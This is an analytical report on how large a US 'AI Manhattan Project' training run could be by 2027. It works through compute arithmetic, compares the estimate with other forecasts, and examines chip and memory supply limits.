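# How large a national AI training project could get by 2027, and how far it could bring AI timelines forward

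## What training compute is and what a national project would mean

A national AI project, often called an "AI Manhattan Project", is a proposal for a government to pool the computing power that private companies now hold and to fund AI on the scale of the atomic bomb program or the Moon landings. The idea reached the US Congress in November 2024. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that such a project could carry out a single training run of about 2e29 FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations (a 2 followed by 29 zeros), by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, and the run would come about two years earlier than the existing trend implies.

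The estimate matters mostly because it affects AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI systems will reach given capabilities, such as matching human experts at every cognitive task. Forecasters use training compute because it has tracked capability better than anything else they can measure. Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024 to larger scale and the rest to other factors, so a training run that happens two years early would not necessarily bring a capability forward by two years.

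### Counting the arithmetic

Training a language model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well. This consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions. Each multiplication or addition of numbers that can have fractional parts is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it, while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second.

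Researchers write these totals in scientific notation because they are so large. For example, 2.1e25 means 2.1 × 10^25, or 21 followed by 24 zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, which adds one to the exponent, so 2e29 is about four orders of magnitude larger than 2.1e25.

Developers seldom publish the total, and analysts have to reconstruct it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for the institute's model database, gives the usual route through hardware:

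training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization × training time in seconds

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure. Utilization is the share of that speed used for useful arithmetic, and it falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory, wait for one another across the network, and repeat work after failures. Large runs typically achieve 30 to 50%, and Berg and Ho assume 40%. According to a summary by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, Microsoft's report on training its MAI-Base-1 model on 8,192 chips lists 51 hours of overhead. Drops in utilization made up 18 of those hours, partly because of checkpointing, which regularly saves the model's state so that a crash does not destroy the run.

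OpenAI has not published the hardware details of GPT-4's run. *GPT-4 Tokens*, an online repost of leaked and unconfirmed details, gives about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, 90 to 100 days and a utilization of 32 to 36%. An A100 peaks at about 312 trillion operations a second, or 3.12e14 FLOP/s. With the middle of each range, the formula gives:

25,000 × 3.12e14 FLOP/s × 0.34 × (95 × 86,400 s) ≈ 2.2e25 FLOP

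The low ends of the ranges give 1.9e25 and the high ends give 2.4e25. The commonly used figure, from Epoch AI, is 2.1e25.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch also relied on secondhand reporting about the hardware. Epoch labels its GPT-4 estimate "speculative" in its documentation, meaning that the 90% interval spans a factor of 31 in either direction. This uncertainty affects the claim of a 10,000-fold jump more than the 2e29 figure, which Berg and Ho estimate from money and chips without using GPT-4.

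When a developer also publishes a model's parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on, analysts can check the hardware estimate against a direct count of operations. For a standard language model, the count is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens (a token is a word or part of one). For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to process it and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the count is 8.4e23 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Records* compares this with a hardware estimate of 7.7e23 FLOP, based on 1.72 million A100 chip-hours at 40% utilization. The two differ by about 9%.

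### Number formats and H100-equivalents

A chip has a different peak speed for each number format. FP16 stores a number in 16 bits and FP8 in 8. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed, because the same memory connections carry twice as many numbers per second and the multiplying circuits are smaller, so more fit on the chip. But fewer bits also mean coarser rounding, which can make training unstable. An Nvidia H100, the chip that dominated AI training in 2023 and 2024, peaks at 1,979 trillion operations a second in FP8 and about half that in FP16. At 40% utilization over 100 days, matching GPT-4's total training compute would take about 6,100 H100s in FP16 or 3,100 in FP8.

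Epoch's database counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee 2025) uses 16-bit speeds when comparing newer hardware with GPT-4, to match the original setting. Berg and Ho's calculation from chip prices instead assumes FP8, which doubles the chips' speed. If an 8-bit operation contributes less to the finished model than a 16-bit one, the headline figure of "10,000 times GPT-4" overstates the gain, but by at most a factor of two, because a developer who found 8-bit operations worth less than half as much could go back to FP16.

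Countries and companies own different kinds of chips, so analysts convert them to a common unit to add them up. One H100-equivalent is the chip capacity that matches the peak 8-bit speed of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates Nvidia's newer GB200 at 2.53 H100-equivalents. The unit compares only theoretical speed and ignores memory and networking, which also affect how well a chip trains a large model.

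### A country's chips, a developer's chips and one run

Public discussion often conflates the compute that a country has, the compute that one developer can use and the compute that goes into one training run, though these amounts differ widely. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. OpenAI could use about 1.74 million at that time (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million), which Epoch estimates was 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute.

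OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all of their computing capacity from cloud companies, so a government that wanted to put the chips OpenAI uses to work on something else would mostly be negotiating with those companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025.

A developer spends most of its compute on serving customers and on experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs account for only a small fraction of developers' spending on compute for research and development. Its median estimate for the Chinese company MiniMax, excluding video models, was about 12%, roughly in line with OpenAI. Epoch AI also estimates that the largest known run, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 246 million H100-hours. A fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025 could supply that many hours in about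 six days, and 13 million H100-equivalents could supply them in under 20 hours. A national project could therefore make the biggest training run much larger without adding any chips to the country's stock.

### How fast the largest runs have grown

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a 90% interval of four- to sixfold for the yearly rate, a doubling time of 5.2 months and a total increase of roughly 10,000-fold. Developers increased compute by using more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. The cost of training rose about 3.5-fold a year.

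In an earlier analysis, with data to May 2024, Epoch recommended assuming that training compute grows by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, and checked that range against past models. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 3e23 FLOP and released it in May 2020. From that starting point, fourfold annual growth predicts a largest run of 1e25 FLOP by March 2023, and fivefold growth predicts 3e25. GPT-4 falls between the two. Epoch also warned that the fitted rate depends on which start date is chosen and how outliers are treated.

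Grok 3, also from xAI, was the first model Epoch AI estimated to have been trained with more than 1e26 FLOP. Epoch lists it at 4.6e26, which Berg and Ho round to 4e26.

| Training run | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3e23 | one-seventieth |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 1 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | about 4e26 | about 20 times |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5e26 | about 24 times |
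| National project (Berg and Ho's estimate) | end of 2027 | about 2e29 | about 10,000 times |

In September 2026 Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but there may be larger ones. Epoch's database covers more than 3,700 models, according to *AI scaling*, but only 38% of the entries have a figure for training compute, and most closed models released in 2026 have no public estimate.

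Companies may well have done larger runs whose size no one outside could estimate. They had the hardware to do so. Lee calculated in December 2025 that Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta could do about 70 GPT-4-scale runs in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took, or about 1.5e27 FLOP, three times Grok 4. Single runs may also have grown more slowly for a time. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because new techniques applied after the main phase of training achieved the same performance with far less compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the large companies were using much of their compute for experiments to find out which training recipes work before committing to an expensive run. The growth rate of 4 to 5 times a year is therefore based on reasonable data up to mid-2025 and much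 less data since.

### What makes a project "national"

Berg and Ho describe a national project with three features. The US government initiates it; it brings together private-sector AI resources, especially compute; and total investment in compute reaches a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program at its peak. They assume ample money and political support and ask what the physical limits would then allow. They leave open how secret the project would be and how much it would rely on private firms, and they neither recommend nor predict such a project.

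Government initiative by itself adds no compute. A government could change who uses existing chips through consolidation, increase the number of chips through spending, or do both.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines a national project by its purpose. In its "US National Project", the government races to develop advanced AI and to establish unilateral control over its development worldwide. Barnett and Scher trace the scenario to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. They consider it unacceptably dangerous, with a high risk of war and of losing control of the AI systems. Berg and Ho's definition doesn't specify a purpose, so their arithmetic would apply equally to a project that used its compute cautiously.

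The political push for a national project began with a November 19, 2024 report from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. MeriTalk reported that the first of the commission's 32 recommendations was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commission defined as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. The commission did not include an investment plan. In discussing the proposal, Axios (2025) described a Washington where both parties wanted to outcompete China and few people wanted to regulate AI companies.

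The Department of Energy then took up the comparison. "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project," Energy Secretary Chris Wright said at an event with OpenAI at Oak Ridge, a laboratory with roots in the original, according to the department's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab*. In July 2025 he called the AI race "the second Manhattan project", according to The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary*. The White House later compared the scale of its Genesis Mission, an AI program under the same department, to that of the Manhattan Project, Tom's Hardware reported.

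Poneman (2024), who is close to the department, argues in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that the analogy between AI and atomic fission breaks down quickly, and so does the case for simply copying the Manhattan Project. He still thinks the institutions the department inherited from the 1940s could be useful. His objection does little to weaken Berg and Ho's estimate, because they use the Manhattan Project mainly as a benchmark for spending, which doesn't require the two technologies to be similar. The project took about 0.4% of GDP in its peak year, compared with 0.8% for NASA under Apollo.

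## How the estimate of 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2027 is built

Berg and Ho estimate the size of the run in two ways. The first takes a government budget the size of Apollo's and calculates how many chips it would buy, which gives a run of 1.2e29 FLOP. The second uses Nvidia's sales to estimate how many chips US companies would own in any case, which gives 3e29 FLOP. The headline figure of 2e29 falls between these results, but Berg and Ho don't explain how they chose it. The second result also doesn't follow from the assumptions used in the first, which would give about 1.9e29 FLOP for the chips US companies would own.

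### Starting from a budget

NASA's peak share of GDP under Apollo, 0.8%, is about $244 billion a year in today's economy. Berg and Ho suppose that a national project spends this much in each of three years, and they put the whole calculation in a note:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2e10 FLOP/s per dollar × 100 days × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2e29 FLOP

The 0.8 at the front has nothing to do with the 0.8% of GDP. It is the share of the budget that goes on hardware once the project has paid its other costs, and it leaves about $195 billion a year. In the first year each dollar buys 2.2e10 FLOP/s of speed in the FP16 format. Chips then improve, so that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much each year, and three years of purchases come to 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 times the first year's:

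$195 billion × 2.2e10 FLOP/s per dollar × 3.99 ≈ 1.7e22 FLOP/s

The 2 at the end of the formula is the switch from FP16 to FP8, which doubles the total speed to 3.4e22 FLOP/s. The project then runs all the chips together for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% utilization:

3.4e22 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64e6 s ≈ 1.2e29 FLOP

This speed corresponds to about 17 million H100-equivalents, though Berg and Ho don't make this conversion themselves. The first year's money buys about 4 million of them, the second year's 6 million and the third year's 7 million.

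A run of 1.2e29 FLOP would use about 5,700 times as much training compute as GPT-4. Berg and Ho round this generously to "about 10,000 times". That figure fits their headline estimate of 2e29 FLOP much better, since 2e29 is about 9,500 times GPT-4's training compute.

Berg and Ho's assumed speed per dollar implies a price of about $45,000 per H100. Epoch AI, in a 2024 report on how far scaling could continue by 2030, used about $30,000 for the chip alone. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, the hardware supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress, put an H100 with its server and networking at $40,000. The price in the budget calculation is therefore reasonable for a working installation, and perhaps a little high. The yearly improvement of 1.3 times matches Epoch AI's 2024 assumptions that the performance of leading chips rises 44% a year and their price 10% (1.44 ÷ 1.10 ≈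 1.31). The result doesn't depend much on this rate. With no improvement the project would reach 8.9e28 FLOP, and with Dean's rate of 1.4 times a year it would reach 1.3e29. A sharp rise in prices would matter more, and Berg and Ho acknowledge that they ignore how a huge government order would affect chip prices.

The dates are a bigger problem. Berg and Ho published in July 2025 and wrote of investment "over the coming three years", which would end in mid-2028. Three years of investment ending in December 2027 would have to start in January 2025, about six months before they published. A 100-day run that ends on December 31, 2027 also has to start in late September, so chips that arrive in the last quarter come too late. Two years of spending instead of three would give 6.8e28 FLOP. A government that began in January 2027 and spent a single year's budget at that year's prices would get about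 5e28 FLOP, for a run in early 2028.

Using Apollo as the benchmark doubles the result compared with using the Manhattan Project, whose 0.4% would be $122 billion a year today. However, the chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* puts the peak of both programs at 0.4%, or roughly $100 billion a year. Berg and Ho's 0.8% for Apollo covers all of NASA, which had other work besides the Moon landings. Their percentages for both programs are also for peak years, but the budget calculation applies the 0.8% for three years in a row.

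### Starting from Nvidia's sales

The other calculation doesn't rely on government spending on chips. Berg and Ho note that $244 billion a year is close to what US companies would spend on Nvidia's AI hardware if Nvidia's revenue stayed on trend. A government could therefore reach a similar scale by combining privately bought chips.

They start with the hardware already in the country. They take Nvidia's data center revenue for 2023 and 2024, multiply each year's revenue by the US share of the world's AI compute, and depreciate the result by a quarter of its original value each year. This gives about $99 billion. For future purchases, they extend the revenue trend, hold the US share constant and assume that hardware makes up 80% of the total cost of owning a data center. This gives an average of about $230 billion a year. They estimate that the old and new hardware together would amount to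 about 27 million H100-equivalents.

If the projection covers three years, the hardware is worth $789 billion, or about $29,000 per H100-equivalent. This is fairly close to the price of about $34,000 implied by the budget calculation. Only $99 billion of the hardware, an eighth of the total, existed when Berg and Ho wrote. The estimate of 27 million H100-equivalents is therefore mostly a forecast of Nvidia's sales, and an error in the revenue trend would affect it far more than an error in the $99 billion. For example, depreciation leads the $99 billion to understate the existing chips' computing power, because a chip doesn't slow down as its value in the accounts falls, but those chips are such a small share of the total that this has little effect on the estimate.

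Berg and Ho say that 27 million H100-equivalents running for 100 days would perform about 3e29 FLOP. They don't show this step. An H100 performs about 2e15 FLOP/s in FP8, and with the same 40% utilization as in the budget calculation the total is:

27 million × 2e15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64e6 s ≈ 1.9e29 FLOP

This check is not in their post, and its result is more than a third below their figure. To reach 3e29 FLOP, the project would need 64% utilization or a run of about 160 days with the same chips, or else 43 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's 2024 report supports the lower result. According to one of its notes, 30 million H100-equivalents at 40% utilization would take three months to perform 2e29 FLOP.

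However, the calculation counts only Nvidia's chips, which lowers the estimate. Berg and Ho note that Google's chips, called TPUs, made up around 25% of AI computing capacity in mid-2024. If Nvidia's 27 million chips were three-quarters of the US total, the total would be 36 million, enough for 2.5e29 FLOP. This adjustment is rough, since it applies a worldwide share from 2024 to the United States in 2027, but it suggests that 1.9e29 FLOP isn't an upper limit.

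The budget calculation gives 1.2e29 FLOP and the sales calculation gives 1.9e29, or about 8,900 times GPT-4's training compute before rounding. The headline estimate of 2e29 is a fair rounding of the sales figure, at the top of the range. But it requires the project to control every Nvidia AI chip in the country and use all of them for one run, including chips that would otherwise be serving customers. The budget calculation doesn't need this demanding condition, because the project buys its own chips.

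Adding the two would give 44 million H100-equivalents and about 3.1e29 FLOP. That would be valid only if chipmakers could fill the government's orders on top of the private ones, and Berg and Ho don't assume they could. If the government's orders displaced private ones, the total would stay close to 27 million.

### How the result changes with the assumptions

Most of the terms in both calculations are multiplied together, so halving any one of them halves the result. The table changes one assumption at a time.

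| Assumption changed | Budget calculation (FLOP) | Sales calculation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None (0.8% of GDP, 100 days, 40% utilization, FP8) | 1.2e29 | 1.9e29 |
| Manhattan Project's share, 0.4% of GDP | 5.9e28 | no change |
| 60-day run | 7.1e28 | 1.1e29 |
| 180-day run | 2.1e29 | 3.4e29 |
| 20% utilization | 5.9e28 | 9.3e28 |
| 30% utilization | 8.9e28 | 1.4e29 |
| 50% utilization | 1.5e29 | 2.3e29 |
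| FP16 | 5.9e28 | 9.3e28 |

The estimate changes a lot if several assumptions change together. A project with the Manhattan Project's share of GDP that trained for 60 days in FP16 at 30% utilization would reach only 1.3e28 FLOP, or about 630 times GPT-4. All the chips in the sales calculation, running for 180 days in FP8 at 50% utilization, would perform 4.2e29 FLOP, or 20,000 times GPT-4. Both extremes are unlikely because they require every assumption to go the same way, but "10,000 times GPT-4" is still accurate only to within a few-fold.

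The 100-day run length is one of the harder assumptions to judge. In 2024 Epoch AI found that training runs had been getting about 20% longer each year since 2010, and it allowed for runs of two to nine months by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, cites more recent reports that the length has settled at around two months. Developers have a reason to keep runs short because chips and training methods keep improving, so a company that starts later can overtake one still finishing a long run. A run of 100 days is somewhat long compared with recent ones, but a government might accept a longer run to reach a greater scale.

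With a fixed deadline, a longer run adds less compute because it has to start earlier, when fewer chips are in place. To finish by December 31, 2027, a 180-day run has to start in early July, with about half of that year's chips still to arrive. If chips arrive evenly through the year and the run uses only those in place at the start, the budget calculation gives about 1.7e29 FLOP for 180 days, compared with 2.1e29 in the table, and about 1.0e29 for 100 days. A project could add chips during the run, but they would contribute for only part of it.

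Utilization could be lower than 40% if much of the run is post-training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text. Post-training increasingly consists of having the model attempt tasks and adjusting it according to how well it did. The model generates these attempts one piece of text at a time, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. Dean assumes 35% utilization in pre-training and 20% in post-training, and he expects post-training to take 60% of the leading company's training compute in 2026 and at least 90% in 2027. If a national project divided its run according to the 2027 split, its utilization would be close to 20%, and the budget calculation would fall to about 6e28 FLOP. An assumption of 40% is therefore optimistic for 2027, though it is reasonable for the large pre-training runs of earlier years.

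### Why other projections differ

Other forecasts from 2024 and 2025 arrive at quite different amounts of compute for the same years, partly because they count different things.

| Projection | Published | What it counts | Amount | By |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | 2024 | largest training cluster, on trend | about 10 million H100-equivalents | 2028 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | largest feasible training run, on trend | 2e29 FLOP | 2030 |
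| Dean | April 2025 | leading company's main training run | 2e28 FLOP in FP16 | March 2027 |
| Berg and Ho | July 2025 | national project's training run | 2e29 FLOP in FP8 | end of 2027 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | largest training run, on trend | 1e29 FLOP | 2030 |

Epoch AI's projection for 2030 is the same size as Berg and Ho's for 2027, but it assumes no national project. Epoch AI started with Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 Meta model trained with 3.8e25 FLOP, and extended growth of 4.1 times a year for six years, which gives about 2e29. It then checked whether shortages of electricity, chips or training data, or delays inside the computer network, would prevent a run of that size. Electricity was the tightest limit, followed by chips, but neither ruled it out. Berg and Ho cite this work for a figure of 3e29 by the end of the decade, which is somewhat more than Epoch AI concluded.

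The three-year difference comes from different assumptions about how much of the chip stock goes into one run. A run of 2e29 FLOP over six months needs about 16 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumed that competing companies would divide the world's chips among themselves and that each would keep some back to serve customers. Its best guess was that the largest run could use 26% of the stock (range 16 to 40%), so the world's stock would have to be several times what the run needs. Berg and Ho's sales calculation gets enough chips sooner because it puts the entire US stock into one run. According to *AI in 2030*, a single frontier run actually uses about 2.5% of installed capacity while it is under way, far less than either assumption.

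A 2e29 FLOP training run would also cost more in 2027 than in 2030. Epoch AI put the hardware for a 2030 run at about $200 billion, or less than $7,000 per H100-equivalent, because it expected chips to improve for six years after 2024. Berg and Ho's budget calculation uses an average of about $34,000 per H100-equivalent, five times as much. Some of the difference comes from their higher starting price, but most of it comes from buying chips earlier, when they have had less time to improve.

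Berg and Ho say that their newer data allow a run about ten times larger than Aschenbrenner estimated for a data center of roughly the same date, but their 27 million chips are only 2.7 times as many as his 10 million. Aschenbrenner took the GPT-4 cluster to be about 10,000 H100-equivalents and assumed growth of half an order of magnitude (about 3.2 times) a year, which leads to a cluster a thousand times larger in 2028, paid for by private companies. A run a thousand times larger than GPT-4 would be 2.1e28 FLOP. Most of the remaining difference between the estimates comes from how chips are converted into FLOP. With Berg and Ho's settings of 100 days, 40% utilization and FP8, Aschenbrenner's 10 million H100-equivalents would perform 6.9e28 FLOP, more than three times as much as scaling up GPT-4 gives. The switch to FP8 accounts for a factor of two, and the rest comes mainly from GPT-4's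 lower utilization and from Aschenbrenner's rounding up of the size of its cluster.

Dean projects that the world will have 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, up from 10 million in March 2025. The shares he gives to US owners add up to about 87 million, over three times Berg and Ho's 27 million. He includes chips from every maker, and he estimates that Nvidia had only about 60% of the market. He also assumes that the cost of an H100-equivalent will fall to $15,000 in 2027 and that worldwide spending on AI data centers will reach $1 trillion that year. If he is right, the sales calculation is much too low, and the same 100-day run on all US-owned chips would use 6e29 FLOP.

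His forecast for 2025 was a little high. He projected 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of that year, while Epoch AI's later estimate of OpenAI's share of the world's compute implies 12 to 17 million. That is close enough that his projection remains plausible, but most of the growth he expects comes in 2026 and 2027.

Dean foresees more chips, but his largest training run is much smaller, at 2e28 FLOP in FP16, or 4e28 if the same chips run in FP8. He expects the leading company to have 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents by December 2027, about the same as the 17 million that Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized budget would buy. If the company used all of them for one 100-day run, it could reach 1.0e29 to 1.4e29 FLOP without any government involvement. In Dean's scenario, however, by late 2027 it uses only about 20% of its compute for training and 35% for research experiments, because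 AI systems are by then doing much of the research and need compute to test their ideas. Dean calls this breakdown a best guess and is more confident in his forecast of chip supply. Still, the breakdown raises a difficulty for any estimate of a national project's largest run, because a project that wanted the most capable AI might also decide that one enormous run was a poor use of its chips.

An Apollo-sized budget also looks less extraordinary next to the private spending in these forecasts. Aschenbrenner expected total AI investment to exceed $1 trillion a year by 2027, about the same as Dean's forecast. A government that spent $244 billion a year would account for about a quarter of that total, and would gain its advantage mainly by putting its chips into a single project.

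Estimates that start from hardware have tended to exceed the training runs that companies then carried out. In a 2024 report, Epoch AI calculated that a company that obtained a quarter of the H100s due to ship that year could complete a run of 6e27 FLOP in six months. The largest known run, for Grok 4, was one-twelfth that size. Even allowing for undisclosed runs, the gap suggests that companies had other uses for their chips. Berg and Ho likewise estimate what the hardware could do if a government gave one training run priority over everything else.

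## Whether government money could buy more chips by 2027

By late 2026, private companies were spending far more on computing than an Apollo-sized budget would provide. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect their capital spending, which covers long-lived assets such as buildings and servers, to total $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Berg and Ho assumed $244 billion a year, or $732 billion over their three-year project, which is about what the four companies expect to spend in 2026 alone.

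The four companies' spending forecasts totaled about $640 billion in January. By July, Amazon had raised its forecast from $200 billion to $220 billion, and Alphabet had raised its range by $20 billion. In October, Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because of delayed "third party capacity deliveries", so its spending was limited by supply rather than money. The four companies spent $207 billion in the third quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) puts their planned spending for the fourth quarter at $232 billion.

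Spending will probably rise again in 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will likely reach a combined $1 trillion. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Bank of America's estimate for the largest cloud companies goes up to $1,163 billion. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on the Colossus data centers it runs in Tennessee, according to a summary of Financial Times reporting in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. SpaceX alone would then outspend an Apollo-sized project, if it follows through on that plan.

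| Spending | Amount per year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project's peak share | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo-era NASA's peak share | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| SpaceX's plan for 2027 | $278 billion | 0.9% |
| Four companies, 2026 forecasts | $720–740 billion | 2.4% |
| Four companies, Fitzgerald's expectation for 2027 | $1 trillion | 3.3% |
| Largest cloud companies, Bank of America's upper estimate for 2027 | $1,163 billion | 3.8% |

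These shares are based on a GDP of about $30.5 trillion, which Berg and Ho's figures imply. GDP has grown since, so the shares for 2026 and 2027 are slightly too high.

The comparison also slightly overstates the companies' domestic spending on AI, because their totals include data centers abroad and things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of its $79 billion total in the third quarter, and Alphabet says about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking. If those proportions hold for all four companies over the year, they will spend roughly $425 billion on computing hardware in 2026. Berg and Ho's project would spend $195 billion a year on hardware, less than half as much.

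### The supply chain and its tightest point

A larger budget produces more compute only if manufacturers can make more chips. An AI chip starts on a silicon wafer, where a factory called a fab prints the circuits that do the arithmetic. The Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of this work at the most advanced level, according to Epoch AI. This step happens roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory that feeds data to the processor quickly. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make it. About eight weeks before shipment, TSMC mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. Other manufacturers then build the chips into servers with circuit boards, power supplies and network connections.

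In late 2024, packaging was the main constraint on AI chip production, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC then raised its packaging capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 by the end of 2025, and memory became the main constraint. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027.

SK hynix, which has almost half of the HBM market, gave strong evidence of that shortage in October 2026. *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2026) reports that the company described its memory as "effectively sold out" through 2029, though this includes sales it was still negotiating. Signed contracts cover a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026), which covers the same earnings call,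 reports that SK hynix has already settled its HBM volumes and prices for 2027 and that customers want more than twice what it can supply.

SK hynix (2026) reported an operating margin of 80%, which a manufacturer can earn only when buyers have few alternatives. That margin is stronger evidence of a shortage than the company's statements about demand or the size of its orders, because sellers have reason to exaggerate demand and buyers who fear a shortage often order more than they need. Some customers are also switching from stacks of 12 memory layers to stacks of eight, so that the limited supply of memory will equip more chips.

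The other steps also have little spare capacity. TSMC said in October that it still couldn't fully meet demand for packaging despite large yearly expansions, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026). Advanced wafers were easier to get in 2025, when the four largest US designers of AI chips used only about 12% of them and could outbid phone and PC makers for more. But Nvidia's new Rubin chips use TSMC's 3-nanometer process, where capacity is scarcer. I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* reports that, according to the research firm TrendForce, Nvidia reserved wafers, packaging, memory and circuit boards early, while companies such as Google secured some components late and ran short. A government that began ordering in 2027 would be even later than those companies.

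### What one year's budget would buy

Supply is still growing quickly. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimate that the total computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Supply can also jump when a better chip arrives. The total computing power of the TPUs shipped by Google's partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the number of chips rose by about 65%.

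The world's stock of AI chips was around 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, judging by OpenAI's share of it. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled that year, so companies added about 10 million. At the 2.5-fold rate, which applies to each year's new chips, they would add 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 62 million in 2027, bringing the total to about 100 million, the same as Dean's forecast. About 60% of the AI compute in existence at the end of 2027 would then come from chips sold that year.

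Suppose a national project spends $244 billion in 2027, while the four companies spend $1 trillion and SpaceX spends $278 billion. The project would account for 16% of the combined spending. If it paid the same prices and spent the same proportion on chips as the companies, it would get about 10 million of the 62 million new H100-equivalents. About two-thirds of those would arrive in time for a 100-day run starting in late September. That run would reach about 4.5e28 FLOP, less than a quarter of Berg and Ho's headline estimate.

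This figure is rough because it leaves out other buyers, includes some private spending unrelated to AI, and doesn't account for installation time. It also depends on suppliers having chips to sell to a newcomer. If output is fixed, every chip the project buys is one fewer for other buyers. With private budgets unchanged, the extra $244 billion would raise average prices by about 19%, and the companies would get 16% fewer chips. In the market of late 2026, higher prices could absorb nearly all of the added money, an effect Berg and Ho left out.

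### How long new supply takes

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated how lead time, the time between deciding to build or buy something and using it, lengthens as investment in compute grows. The last column of this table adds the date of use that their estimates imply for a decision made in January 2027.

| What the investor has to do | Scale of investment | Lead time | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|
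| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 | January 2027 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years | mid-2027 |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years | 2028 |
| Build a very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | 2029 |
| Upgrade a fab substantially | $30 billion | about 2 years | early 2029 |
| Build a new advanced fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years | 2031 |

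Buying chips takes half a year for orders of up to $1 billion, which manufacturers can fill from existing output. An order of $244 billion is close to the size at which Edelman and Ho think the industry needs new fabs. The project could therefore get some chips by mid-2027, but its money would take years to increase chip production.

Upgrading an existing fab takes about two years. The equipment, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and the fab then has to install it and reduce the share of defective chips. For a new fab, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, gives times similar to Edelman and Ho's. According to the industry site SemiWiki, he said construction takes two to three years, with "no shortcuts", and reaching full output takes another one to two.

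TSMC's schedule looks faster than this. It confirmed in October 2026 that it would add a 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, Taiwan, and start volume production there in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. But companies usually announce a fab after doing much of the planning, and a fab takes time to reach full output after volume production starts. Even this unusually quick project will produce no chips for a training run in 2027. TSMC's second Arizona fab will also be too late, because it should start production in the third quarter of 2027 and a chip ships about 16 weeks after TSMC makes its circuits.

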